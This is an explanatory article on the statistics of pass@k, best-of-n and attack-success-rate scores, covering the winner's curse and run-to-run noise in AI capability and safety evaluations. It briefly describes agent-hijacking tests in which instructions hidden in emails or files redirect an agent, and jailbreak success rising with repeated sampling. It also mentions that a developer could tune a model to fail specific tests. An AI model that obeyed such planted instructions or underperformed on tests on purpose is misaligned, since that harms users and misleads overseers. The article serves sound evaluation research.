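# Separating Real Capability Gains from Sampling Luck in Best-of-n and Pass@k Evaluations

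## What a score from repeated attempts measures

Pass@k and best-of-n score an AI model on several tries at the same task. A language model's output varies from run to run, usually because each word is picked partly at random, so a model may fail a task once and solve it on the next try. Developers, government institutes and academic researchers therefore often run each task many times and count it as solved if any run succeeds, or they try several prompts and tools and report the best result. They use these scores to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack, for example, and whether it has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government has said it will act. But the scores rise with the number of tries even when the model has not changed.

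If a model solves a task in 5% of its attempts, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of at least one success. Two testers can therefore correctly report 5% and 40% for the same model if one measures success per attempt and the other measures success within ten attempts.

### The scores and the formula behind them

An attempt, in what follows, is one independent run of a model on one task, which ends in success or failure. The per-attempt success probability, p, is the chance that a given model solves a given task in one attempt. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then

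1 − (1 − p)^k

because the model has to fail all k times to miss the task altogether. Averaging over a set of tasks turns these probabilities into scores. Pass@1 is the average of p, and pass@k is the share of tasks that the model can be expected to solve at least once in k attempts. The formula holds only if every attempt is a fresh draw with the same p, as Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out. An agent that reads the error message from its failed program and repairs the code does not meet that condition, and neither does an attacker who rewords a request after each refusal.

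The idea comes from research on programs that write programs. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, built a system that translated pseudocode into C++ and reported its "success rate at B", the share of problems for which it found an acceptable program within B trials. Each trial allowed one compilation and one run against test cases. The system succeeded on 44.7% of the problems with 100 trials, against about 25% with only its most probable translation. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credited that work for the metric and applied it, under the name pass@k, to Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. Their test set had 164 hand-written Python problems, each with unit tests, which run the code and compare its output with the right answer. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with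 100. Chen and colleagues defended allowing many attempts by pointing out that human programmers also go through several versions and bug fixes before their code works.

They printed three of the problems with Codex's success probability on each: 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives the following for those three.

| Per-attempt probability p | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts | Success in all of 10 attempts |
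|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99% | over 99% | 35% |
| 0.17 | 84% | over 99% | under 0.1% |
| 0.005 | 5% | 39% | under 0.1% |
| Average of the three | 63% | 80% | 12% |

Pass@1 for this tiny test set is 36%. Putting that average into the formula gives 99% for ten attempts, but the true figure is 63%, because the easy problem's high p doesn't make the hard one more likely to be solved. Pass@k depends on the spread of difficulty as well as on pass@1, so the ranking of two models can reverse as k grows. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, found such a reversal between two versions of one coding model. The version trained to follow instructions did much better on a single sample, but the base version overtook it at larger k, apparently because its outputs were more varied.

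The table's last column shows a stricter score, pass^k, which is the expected share of tasks that the model solves in all of k attempts. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *τ-bench* for customer-service agents, because companies want an agent to handle the same request properly every time. In their simulated shop, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of tasks in one attempt and about 25% in all of eight. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%, so the model must have been almost certain to solve some tasks and unreliable on the rest.

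Best-of-n means producing n outputs, or n candidate setups, and keeping the one with the highest score. Whether this matches pass@k depends on how the output is chosen. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the best of k samples when an oracle that already knows the unit tests chooses. A version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of problems with one sample and 77.5% when the testers used the unit tests to pick from 100 samples. When they instead picked the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%.

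In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a small Llama 3 model up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the accuracy of the best automatic method for choosing a final answer rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. A user with no way to recognise the right answer would have gained almost nothing from the extra 9,900 attempts. Brown and colleagues also observe that, with unlimited samples, any model that gives every possible text some probability would solve every problem, so pass@k at a very large k stops separating strong models from weak ones.

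### Why safety testers allow many attempts

Safety testing's version of pass@k is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a grader judges at least one response harmful. The grader may be a program, a model or a person. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because most readers will take the figure for a fraction of attacks when it is a fraction of the attacker's goals.

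In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) argue that single-attempt tests give a less realistic picture of risk, because an attacker who can easily retry will do so. They tested five attacks that hide instructions in an email or file that an AI agent will read. Against an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% when they tried each attack 25 times. Kazdan and colleagues add that a provider with hundreds of millions of daily users will see rare outputs even if nobody is looking for them.

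Giving a model more attempts is also a form of elicitation, the work testers do to bring out a model's full ability, for instance with better prompts or tools. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, argues in its guidelines that testers should measure what a model could do after a moderate amount of elicitation. Its reasons are that someone may steal the model and modify it, that users will try many approaches, and that a developer could have tuned the model to fail the specific test. METR calls its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation using them when it published them.

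The gain from elicitation is a kind of uplift, meaning improvement over a stated comparison, and its size can depend heavily on the comparison chosen. Wang and colleagues reported that their search method solved 77.0% of a set of programming problems within 200 attempts. The best result for any model without search was 41.4% on one attempt and 60.6% within 200. The method's uplift is therefore about 36 points over a single attempt without search, but about 16 points when both sides get 200 attempts.

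### Four meanings of luck

A critic who attributes a high score to luck may mean that the tester allowed more attempts, did too few runs, or kept the best of several setups, or that the grader was wrong. These have different remedies, and allowing more attempts is not necessarily an error.

Allowing more attempts changes the estimand, the quantity a score is meant to estimate. Pass@1 and pass@100 measure different quantities, as two-year and three-year survival rates do in medicine. Chouldechova and colleagues, who use this analogy, point out that a new drug is not superior just because more patients were alive after two years on it than after three years on the old one. They show the same mistake in an earlier paper, which compared two ways of making a Llama 2 model comply with harmful requests and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the testers drew 392 responses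 per request and counted the request as a success if the top-scoring response was harmful. For the second, they drew only one response. Under the 392-response rule, a request with a 1% chance of producing a harmful response each time would succeed 98% of the time. A larger sample would not fix the comparison, because the two rates measure different quantities even if both are accurate.

When the person who would misuse the model also has k attempts, pass@k is the right estimand, and it is a mistake to call the result luck. If a hijacker can send the same poisoned email 25 times, CAISI's 80% is the relevant success rate, and the 57% for a single attempt understates the danger. This reasoning requires that the attacker can retry easily and recognise a success. It fits software that either runs or crashes much better than a long plan whose flaws appear only after weeks of work, for which pass@100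 is close to an upper bound. The score misleads when a reader takes it for per-attempt ability or compares it with a score at another k. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governmental members, says more generally that the choice between pass@k, a majority vote and a plain average "affects what is being measured", and asks testers to document it.

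A finite number of runs gives only a noisy estimate of p, and hence of pass@k. If two laboratories each give the 5% model ten attempts at the task, there is a 48% chance that one sees at least one success and the other sees none. Both are measuring the same quantity correctly, and more runs would bring their estimates together.

Selection among setups is harder for outsiders to detect. METR advises testers who have several versions of an agent to use the highest-performing one, which makes sense if the aim is to find the most the model can do. But each version's score is noisy, and the top scorer probably benefited from luck, so its score tends to exceed its true performance (the winner's curse). Its lead may disappear when someone runs it again, whereas every success counted in pass@k with a sound grader did happen. The International Network recommends tuning on one set of tasks and reporting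 results on another, and it calls the failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. METR's guidelines also keep a development set separate from the test set.

Grading errors can also inflate the score. A false success is a failed attempt that the grader marks as a success. When only one success is needed, every further attempt is another chance for a false success, so the error can grow with k even if the grader is accurate on most single responses. Adding runs reduces noise but not this error.

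### Which way extra attempts push the score

When an evaluation measures a capability, keeping the best of several attempts can raise the score but cannot lower it, so a model looks more useful, or more dangerous, as the number of attempts, k, grows.

Repeated attempts can raise or lower an alignment score, which is meant to show whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request in 5% of attempts and refuses in the rest. On one attempt, it looks 95% safe. If the tester draws ten outputs and an accurate scorer keeps the safest, the kept output is harmful only when all ten are, which happens about once in ten trillion trials. If the tester instead counts the request as failed when any of the ten is harmful, the model fails 40% of the time. The attack success rate over k attempts is pass@k with harm counted as success, and the chance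 that the model stays safe in all k attempts is pass^k for safe behaviour.

Either rule can suit a real situation. A company whose product generates ten drafts and shows only the safest should test the model and filter together, though the result would not apply to a stolen copy that runs without the filter. Counting any harmful output is more suitable for assessing the risk from a persistent attacker. The International Network recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. The freedom to choose also allows slanted reporting. A developer could report dangerous capabilities at pass@1 and alignment at best-of-n, making the model look reassuring on both. A critic could make the same model look worse by reporting the capabilities at pass@100 and counting any harmful output in 100 attempts.

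*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the second rule can move a result. In its main benchmark, Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, had an attack success rate of zero on 50 harmful requests sent without any trick or rewording. The researchers then sent each request to the same model 100 times, at the default setting of a common program for running such models. The success rate rose to 50% when another language model graded the answers against written criteria, and to 100% with a keyword check, which counts any response as harmful unless it contains a listed refusal phrase. Some of the responses were incoherent or off the subject. The rise from zero came with the extra attempts, while the gap between 50% and 100% is a disagreement between graders. Even the 50% figure is uncertain, because the researchers had no human labels against which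 to check the language model's grades.

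## What probability theory says chance alone can produce

Probability theory can predict how much extra attempts alone will raise a score if the tester knows how the success probability varies from task to task. When a tester compares several prompts or tools and reports the best one, the theory can also predict how much luck raises the best score, provided the tester knows how noisy the scores are and how many setups were compared.

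### Tasks of unequal difficulty

As with the three Codex problems, using pass@1 as p in 1 − (1 − p)^k overstates pass@k unless the model has the same success probability on every task. On the full set of 164 problems, Codex's pass@1 of 28.8% would give a pass@100 of almost 100%, but its true pass@100 is 70.2%.

Two hypothetical models illustrate the problem. Model A succeeds in 50% of its attempts on half of the tasks and never succeeds on the rest. Model B succeeds in 10% of its attempts on every task.

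| Attempts per task | Model A | Model B | Shortcut applied to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| 5 | 48% | 41% | 76% |
| 6 | 49% | 47% | 82% |
| 7 | 50% | 52% | 87% |
| 20 | 50% | 88% | 99.7% |

A scores far higher than B on one attempt, but B overtakes it on the seventh. By 20 attempts, B solves 88% of the tasks, while A has already solved every task it can. The shortcut estimates A's pass@20 at nearly twice its true value and wrongly ranks A above B.

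The 99.7% figure would be correct if each of the 20 attempts were on a different task chosen at random. When all 20 are on the same task, each failure makes it more likely that the task is one A can't do. A's chance of success on a random task is 25% on the first attempt, 17% on the second if the first failed, and 10% on the third if the first two failed.

The general reason is the shape of the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k, which climbs steeply near p = 0 and then flattens. With 20 attempts, raising p from 0 to 0.01 on a task increases the chance of solving it by 18 percentage points. Lowering p from 0.50 to 0.49 on another task reduces that task's chance by less than a ten-thousandth of a point. A curve that bends this way is concave, and by Jensen's inequality, the average of its values at several points never exceeds its value at the average point. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling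 Hurts*, use this to prove that the shortcut gives only an upper bound on pass@k. They also show that spreading the difficulties further apart, with the same average, can only widen the gap.

A change that only evens out p across tasks therefore raises pass@k and leaves pass@1 unchanged. Suppose a new prompt lowers A's success probability from 0.50 to 0.45 on the tasks it could already do and raises it from 0 to 0.05 on the others. Pass@1 is still 25%, but pass@20 rises from 50% to 82%. If the prompt evened out p completely, to 0.25 on every task, pass@20 would reach the shortcut's 99.7%. A single attempt is no more likely to succeed on average, so it would be wrong to say the new prompt makes the model more accurate.

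Training can also have the opposite effect. If a developer's training turned B into A, pass@1 would rise from 10% to 25% and pass@20 would fall from 88% to 50%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) addresses this problem in reinforcement learning that rewards a model whenever an automatic checker accepts its answer. It recommends reporting the whole curve from 1 to 256 attempts, and holds that a method has not solved the problem if it improves pass@1 but lowers pass@256 below the original model's. The reversal that Wang and colleagues found between the base and instruction-trained versions of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a coding model, is a real case of crossing curves. They saw the same trend for many, but not all, of the models and benchmarks they tried.

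To test whether two curves can cross, we compare the share of tasks on which each model's success probability reaches each threshold between 0 and 1. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proves that if one model's share is at least as large as the other's at every threshold, its pass@k is at least as large for every k. Neither A nor B meets this condition, because B has the larger share at thresholds up to 0.1 and A has the larger share from there to 0.5.

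The same work shows that pass@k is a weighted average of these shares, with weight k(1 − t)^(k−1) on threshold t. With one attempt, all thresholds count equally. With 20 attempts, 88% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.1, so pass@20 mostly measures how many tasks a model solves at least occasionally. As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks that the model has any chance of solving, which is 50% for A and 100% for B.

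Real models seem more like A than B. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) fitted beta distributions, a flexible family of curves, to the success rates of three models. The fitted rates cluster near zero, and one model, Llama-3-70B, has a second peak near certain success. A beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 0.9 has this two-peaked shape. Its average is 10%, the same as B's, but its pass@20 is only 31%, compared with 88% for B.

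For pass^k, which requires success in every attempt, putting the average success rate into the formula gives too low a figure instead, because the curve p^k bends upwards. Model A solves 12.5% of tasks twice in a row, but this shortcut gives 6%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) corrects both scores by calculating the score for each task before taking the average.

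Even then, the tester has to estimate p for each task from a limited number of runs, and the bend in the curve causes a second error. The earlier task with a 5% success rate per attempt has a 40% chance of success within ten attempts. If a tester runs it ten times and puts the observed success rate into the formula, the estimate is zero whenever all ten runs fail, and over many repetitions the estimates average 28%. This method therefore makes pass@k too low, the opposite of the error from pooling the tasks.

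The standard estimator avoids the second error. If c of n runs succeeded, it takes

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success. For the ten runs above, with k = 10, it gives either 0 or 1, which is useless as an estimate for a single task, but it averages the correct 40%. Averaged over hundreds of tasks, it gives a usable score.

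### Unequal chances within one task

Uneven probabilities have the opposite effect when they vary among the attempts at a single task. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at a task with a prompt that never works and ten with a prompt that works 10% of the time. The chance of at least one success is 65%, compared with 64% for twenty attempts that each have the average chance of 5%. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the fact that a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean to prove that, for a fixed average chance per attempt, the probability that all attempts fail is highest when the chances are equal.

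The advantage here is only one point, but the tester loses far more if all 20 attempts depend on a single coin toss between the prompts. Half the time, every attempt will use the useless prompt, so the chance of success falls to 44%.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that the outcomes of a language model's attempts can be strongly correlated. They asked GPT-4o-mini for five outline solutions to each of 75 programming problems and then had it write 25 programs from each outline. The success rate for a given outline tended towards either 0% or 100%, so 25 programs from one outline provide far less information than 25 fresh attempts. Starting every attempt from the original problem avoids this difficulty. Bay and Yearick looked for remaining dependence between attempts at the same problem in published records and measured it as close to zero.

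### The highest of several noisy scores

The chance of at least one success also matters when a tester tries several setups and keeps the best. Suppose the tester tries 20 prompts on a test of 100 questions, and the model's true average is 50% with each prompt. Each prompt's score has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. Any one prompt has less than a 3% chance of scoring 60% or more, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 44% if their errors are independent.

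The same reasoning gives the winner's average score. If F(x) is the chance that one score falls below x, the chance that all n scores do is F(x)^n, which gives the full distribution of the highest score. For a normal distribution (bell curve), the average highest score has no simple formula but can be computed numerically. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it for up to 200 draws, and *Distribution of the maximum of random variables* (Grossmann, 2022) calculates it for 1,000. The last column below applies these figures to prompts that all have a true score of 50%.

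| Number of candidates n | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | √(2 ln n) | Average score of the winning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 52.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 57.7% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 59.3% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 62.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 66.2% |

The top scorer among 20 equally good prompts thus averages about 59%, and in 95% of such comparisons it scores between roughly 55% and 65%. The runner-up averages 57%, so the results will usually show a clear winner even though no prompt is better than the others. A developer who tested an old model with one prompt and a new one with the best of 20 would on average report a gain of about nine points, even if the two models were identical.

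The expected maximum grows very slowly, roughly like √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. It takes about 500 candidates to get twice the inflation that ten produce. As the third column shows, √(2 ln n) is a poor estimate of the maximum at realistic sizes. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, calculate that it gives 2.80 for 50 draws, where the true value is 2.25, and say people should stop using it "unless n is fantastically large". They suggest a much better approximation, the point on the bell curve that a single draw exceeds with probability 0.56/n.

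The rough expression is more useful as an upper bound. *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) shows that the expected maximum of n normal variables with mean zero never exceeds √(2 ln n) standard deviations, whether or not the variables are independent. The average inflation for the 20 prompts is therefore at most 12.2 points.

Adding questions reduces the winner's inflated score faster than removing prompts does. Cutting the number of prompts from 20 to ten lowers the winner's average score by 1.6 points, but testing all 20 on 400 questions lowers it by 4.7, because the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026), which corrects AI leaderboards for this bias, uses this relation to derive a rule for test size. By that rule, keeping the average inflation among 20 equally good prompts below one point would take about 8,700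 questions.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts studied this problem long before anyone was comparing prompts. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered a manager who estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the manager should expect the chosen project to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average. AI researchers usually call this effect the winner's curse.

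*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof in two steps. The pick is the project with the highest estimate, and the best project is the one with the highest true value. The disappointment is the pick's estimate minus its true value. Replacing the pick's true value with the best project's true value cannot increase this difference, because no project is worth more than the best one. Replacing the pick's estimate with the best project's estimate cannot increase it either, because no estimate is higher than the pick's. The result is the best project's estimate minus its own true value, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The average disappointment is therefore zero or more. The proof does not assume a bell curve or independence, so those assumptions affect only the size of the curse.

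The size of the curse depends on how much the candidates' true values differ. It is largest when they are equal, because there is then no real difference to detect. Smith and Winkler simulated three projects with evenly spaced true values, but a programming error made the curse appear to shrink too quickly as the spacing grew. According to their 2007 correction, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the noise when the projects are equal, 0.54 when the spacing is one standard deviation (originally reported as 0.22), and 0.21 when the spacing is two (originally 0.05).

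A tester can usually pick the best prompt and still report too high a score. In the earlier test, if three prompts had true scores five points apart, the tester would pick the best one 73% of the time, but the winner's score would still be 2.7 points too high on average.

The winner's curse can also produce a large apparent benefit where none exists. Bastani and colleagues (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied algorithms for deciding where to place refugees. Evaluators often use a statistical model to predict how each person would fare in each place. When the same model both chose the placements and estimated how much they helped, evaluations showed gains of around 60% even when the true effect was zero. Published claims for such algorithms range from 22% to 75%.

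### Candidates that share their errors

Scores for prompts tested on the same questions tend to rise and fall together, because an easy set of questions raises all their scores. Smith and Winkler illustrate how this correlation affects selection bias with two equally good options, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, so the option with the higher estimate is overestimated on average. If the errors are identical, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so choosing between them adds no bias.

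For normal errors the reduction has an exact form. Let every pair of candidates have the same correlation r, between 0 and 1. Each candidate's error, in standard deviations, then behaves like

√r × (shared luck) + √(1 − r) × (own luck)

where the shared luck and each candidate's own luck are independent draws from the standard bell curve. The split keeps each error's variance at r + (1 − r) = 1 and makes the correlation between any two errors r. *The graph alignment problem* (2024) uses this device in a proof about maxima. The shared part is the same for everyone, so it can't affect who wins, and it averages zero. The expected maximum is therefore the value for independent candidates multiplied by √(1 − r). Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, show more generally how to obtain the averages for every rank, and not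 just the first, from the independent case.

With a correlation of 0.5 between scores, the winner of the 20 equal prompts averages 56.6% instead of 59.3%. With a correlation of 0.9, it averages 53.0%. Negative correlation would increase the inflation, but 20 scores can't all be strongly negatively correlated. If every pair has the same correlation, it can't be lower than −1/19, which increases the inflation by less than 3%.

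Correlation reduces only the part of the error that comes from choosing among prompts. In the example with r = 0.5, the shared luck still has a standard deviation of 3.5 points and could raise or lower the whole table of scores. Detecting shared luck that came from the choice of questions requires new questions, because rerunning every prompt on the same ones would not reveal it.

### How much of the winner's lead is real

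Candidates usually differ somewhat, so part of the winner's lead reflects a real difference. The lead here is the winner's score minus the average score of all candidates, not the gap to the runner-up.

Suppose the candidates' true scores follow a bell curve around their average, and each observed score adds independent normal noise. Write t for a candidate's true distance from the average and e for its noise, so that the observed distance is t + e. With normal variables, the best guess of t from t + e is a straight line through zero. The line's slope is the covariance of t with t + e, divided by the variance of t + e. Because t and e are independent, that covariance is simply the variance of t, and the variance of t + e is the sum of the two variances. The expected real share of an observed lead is therefore

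true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

This holds for the winner as well as for a candidate picked at random. If the tester already knows the average, the two variances and a candidate's own score, learning that the others scored lower adds no information about that candidate's true ability.

If 20 prompts have true scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, and testing adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 4 points, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5 points. When both are normally distributed, the top observed score averages 1.87 × 5, or about 9.3 points, above the mean. On average, 9/25 (36%) of that lead, or about 3.4 points, is real, and the other 6 points are luck.

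The 20 equal prompts produced the same 9.3-point lead from 5 points of noise alone. A tester can't distinguish the two cases from the scores alone. The tester also has to know the noise variance, either from repeated runs or from the number of questions, and subtract it from the observed variance. With 100 questions and scores near 50%, the noise variance is 25, which accounts for all of the observed variance. With about 156 questions, it is 16, which leaves 9 for true differences.

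With only 20 prompts, this subtraction is rough. The observed variance of 25 has a standard error of about 8, so even if the tester knew the noise exactly, the range within one standard error would put the real share anywhere from 5% to 52%.

Testing more prompts increases the winner's expected lead, but the share of that lead that is real stays the same. The winner of 100 such prompts leads by 12.5 points on average, of which 4.5 are real. So trying more prompts does find better ones, but the reported gain is larger than the real improvement.

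For elicitation, the tester may want to know how well the model can do with the best available prompt. The truly best of the 20 prompts lies 5.6 points above the average. If the average is 50%, that prompt has a true score of 55.6%, but the tester reports 59.3% for a prompt whose true score is 53.4%. The reported score is too high even for the best prompt, and the chosen prompt is about two points worse than the best one.

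When the noise in the scores is correlated, a larger share of the winner's lead is real. Comparing each score with the average cancels the shared part of the noise, so only a fraction 1 − r of the noise variance remains. With r = 0.5 in the same example, the noise variance drops from 16 to 8 and the real share rises to 9/17, or 53%. The average lead shrinks to 7.7 points, of which 4.1 are real.

Smith and Winkler recommend using this kind of calculation to pull each estimate towards the average before choosing, which can change the winner. Suppose prompts average 50% with a true standard deviation of 3 points. One prompt scores 62% on 50 questions and another scores 59% on 400. The formula keeps 15% of the first prompt's lead over the average and 59% of the second's. The expected true scores are then 51.8% and 55.3%, so the second prompt is the better choice.

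If the distribution of true values is known, this removes the bias completely, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains. Ben-Haim objects that the analyst has to get the distribution from somewhere. For prompts and tools, there is seldom a long record of similar candidates from which to estimate it. Retesting the winner on separate questions gives an unbiased score without requiring the distribution.

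### Where normality and independence fail

The normal distribution approximates scores well near 50% on 100 questions, but less well near zero, where many dangerous capabilities would first appear. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true success rate of 2% and are tested on 100 tasks. The normal approximation gives an expected top score of 4.6%, while the exact calculation gives 5.0%, two and a half times the true rate. The exact figure is higher because the actual distribution of successes has a longer upper tail.

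Some measures have much longer tails. DasGupta and colleagues also treat the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but produces extreme values far more often. The typical maximum of n Cauchy draws grows almost in proportion to n, from about 9 for 20 draws to about 460 for 1,000. A percentage can't grow this way because it stops at 100, but an open-ended score, such as money earned by an agent, might come closer. The limit laws for such tails matter more for forecasting rare successes than for comparing a few prompts.

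True ability may not follow a bell curve either, and for safety testing this is probably the more serious failure. For example, 19 prompts might truly score 50% and one might score 65% because it gives the model a tool it needed. With noise of 4 points, the exceptional prompt scores highest about 95% of the time. Its true lead over the average is 14.25 points, but applying the formula to the overall variances would attribute only 40% of that lead to real ability, so a genuine breakthrough would look like mostly luck. An evaluator who sees one candidate far ahead of a closely grouped field should retest it before shrinking its score.

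Questions, like candidates, may not be independent. A model may pass or fail a group of questions together if they all depend on the same document or piece of software. In the extreme case, 100 questions might form 20 groups of five, each answered all right or all wrong. The test then has only 20 independent results, its noise is 11 points instead of 5, and the best of 20 equally good prompts averages 71%. A tester who used the usual formula for 100 questions would mistake most of that lead for a real gain.

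The number of candidates, n, may be unclear. It includes every setup that would have been reported if it had scored highest, even those the tester dropped along the way. Many testers have no fixed list and rewrite the leading prompt after each look at the results. Each new prompt then depends on the same questions used to score it, so its score may be too high even before the tester makes a final choice. Neither the table of expected maxima nor Nobel's ceiling covers that case, since both assume that each candidate's error averages zero.

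## How much scores move when the same system is run again

A tester who wants to correct for luck needs to know how noisy the scores are. The tester can easily measure part of this noise by running the same system again on the same tasks and seeing how far the score moves.

### Ten runs of the same coding agents

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) repeatedly ran the same systems on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real problems reported by users of open-source software. An agent has to change the code so that a set of unit tests passes. They tested three models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training as a coding agent), and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran at two temperatures and in two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and return the results to it. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks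 each token (a word or piece of a word), and at 0 the model should always pick the most probable one. Each of the twelve combinations went through all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

Most developers report a single full run, meaning one attempt at each task. In this experiment, the best and worst of ten full runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup. DeepSWE-preview in one scaffold averaged 34.4%, but a developer who ran it once could have reported a score as low as 31.6% or as high as 37.0%. The standard deviation across full runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

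Setting the temperature to 0 did not make scores more consistent. Standard deviations were still 1.0 to 1.8 points, and above 1.5 in three of the six setups. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic depends on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. In one pair of attempts at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first attempt put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched more widely and solved the task.

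Bjarnason and colleagues also found that the variation was never smaller at temperature 0 than at the normal setting, and was sometimes larger. But a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter of its size, so even the largest relative increase, from 0.7 to 1.2 points, could easily be chance.

Some differences between temperatures were far too large to be noise. In the simpler scaffold, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0, a gap of more than 20 standard errors. Devstral-2 showed no detectable difference, averaging 63.5% and 63.8% at its two temperatures.

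### What a gain of two or three points can mean

How many full runs does it take to confirm a small gain? Suppose two agents each get n full runs, and the standard deviation between runs is σ for both. The difference between their averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The usual test counts a difference as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens 5% of the time when the agents are equally good. For the test to detect a true gain of Δ in 80% of experiments, Δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors above that line, or 2.80 in all. Solving for n gives

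n = 2 × (2.80 × σ / Δ)²

Using the median σ of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 full runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. By the same formula, detecting a 3-point gain takes 4 runs per agent. With one run each, the test would reliably detect only gains of at least 5.9 points.

Many published gains are smaller than that and come from single runs. If two identical agents each have one full run, one will lead by at least 2 points about 35% of the time, and by at least 3 points about 16% of the time. A developer who ran one agent ten times and published only the best run would report a score that is, on average, 2.3 points above the agent's mean (see the table of expected maxima above).

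Applying a significance test to two single runs doesn't help much either. If the true gain is 2 points, the test detects it only about one time in six, and only when the observed gain is at least 4.2 points, more than twice the true gain. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) makes the general point that experiments with too few runs miss most real effects and exaggerate the ones they find.

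Jarmak also gives an example from a tool that draws test tasks from a project's past code changes. One configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of five tasks, mostly because of a 0.300 lead on one task. After three more runs of each configuration, the overall lead was 0.0035 (95% confidence interval −0.0005 to 0.0074). The lead on that task was zero, and the original gap had come from a single unusually low score.

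The σ in the power calculation varies with the model, the tasks and the scaffold, so other testers should not reuse it without checking. The calculation also assumes that scores are normally distributed across runs. Eleven of the twelve setups passed a normality test, but with ten runs the test can detect only large departures. A lead of 2 or 3 points from single runs may be real, but chance would often produce one that large without any gain.

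### Two ways to estimate pass@k

For pass@k, the choice of estimator can matter as much as the number of runs. The standard estimator, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) for c successes in n attempts, is unbiased because any k different attempts are a fair sample.

The alternative is to put the observed success rate, c/n, into the formula for k attempts. This amounts to drawing k times from the n attempts with replacement, putting each one back before the next draw, and it gives

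1 − (1 − c/n)^k

In *CARM*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used this version, with 16 attempts per problem, to report how a training method affected a model's results on competition mathematics. They say that it is not the standard pass@k.

The two can differ a lot. The table compares them for one success in 16 attempts, then gives each one's average over many repetitions of the test if the true p is 1/16.

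| k | Standard, 1 success in 16 | With replacement, 1 success in 16 | Average of standard if p = 1/16 | Average of with-replacement if p = 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 23% | 23% | 21% |
| 8 | 50% | 40% | 40% | 34% |
| 16 | 100% | 64% | 64% | 48% |

The fourth column is also the true pass@k. The second estimator is too low because drawing with replacement can pick the same attempt more than once. Sixteen draws from 16 attempts contain only about ten different attempts on average, so they offer fewer chances of success than 16 new attempts would.

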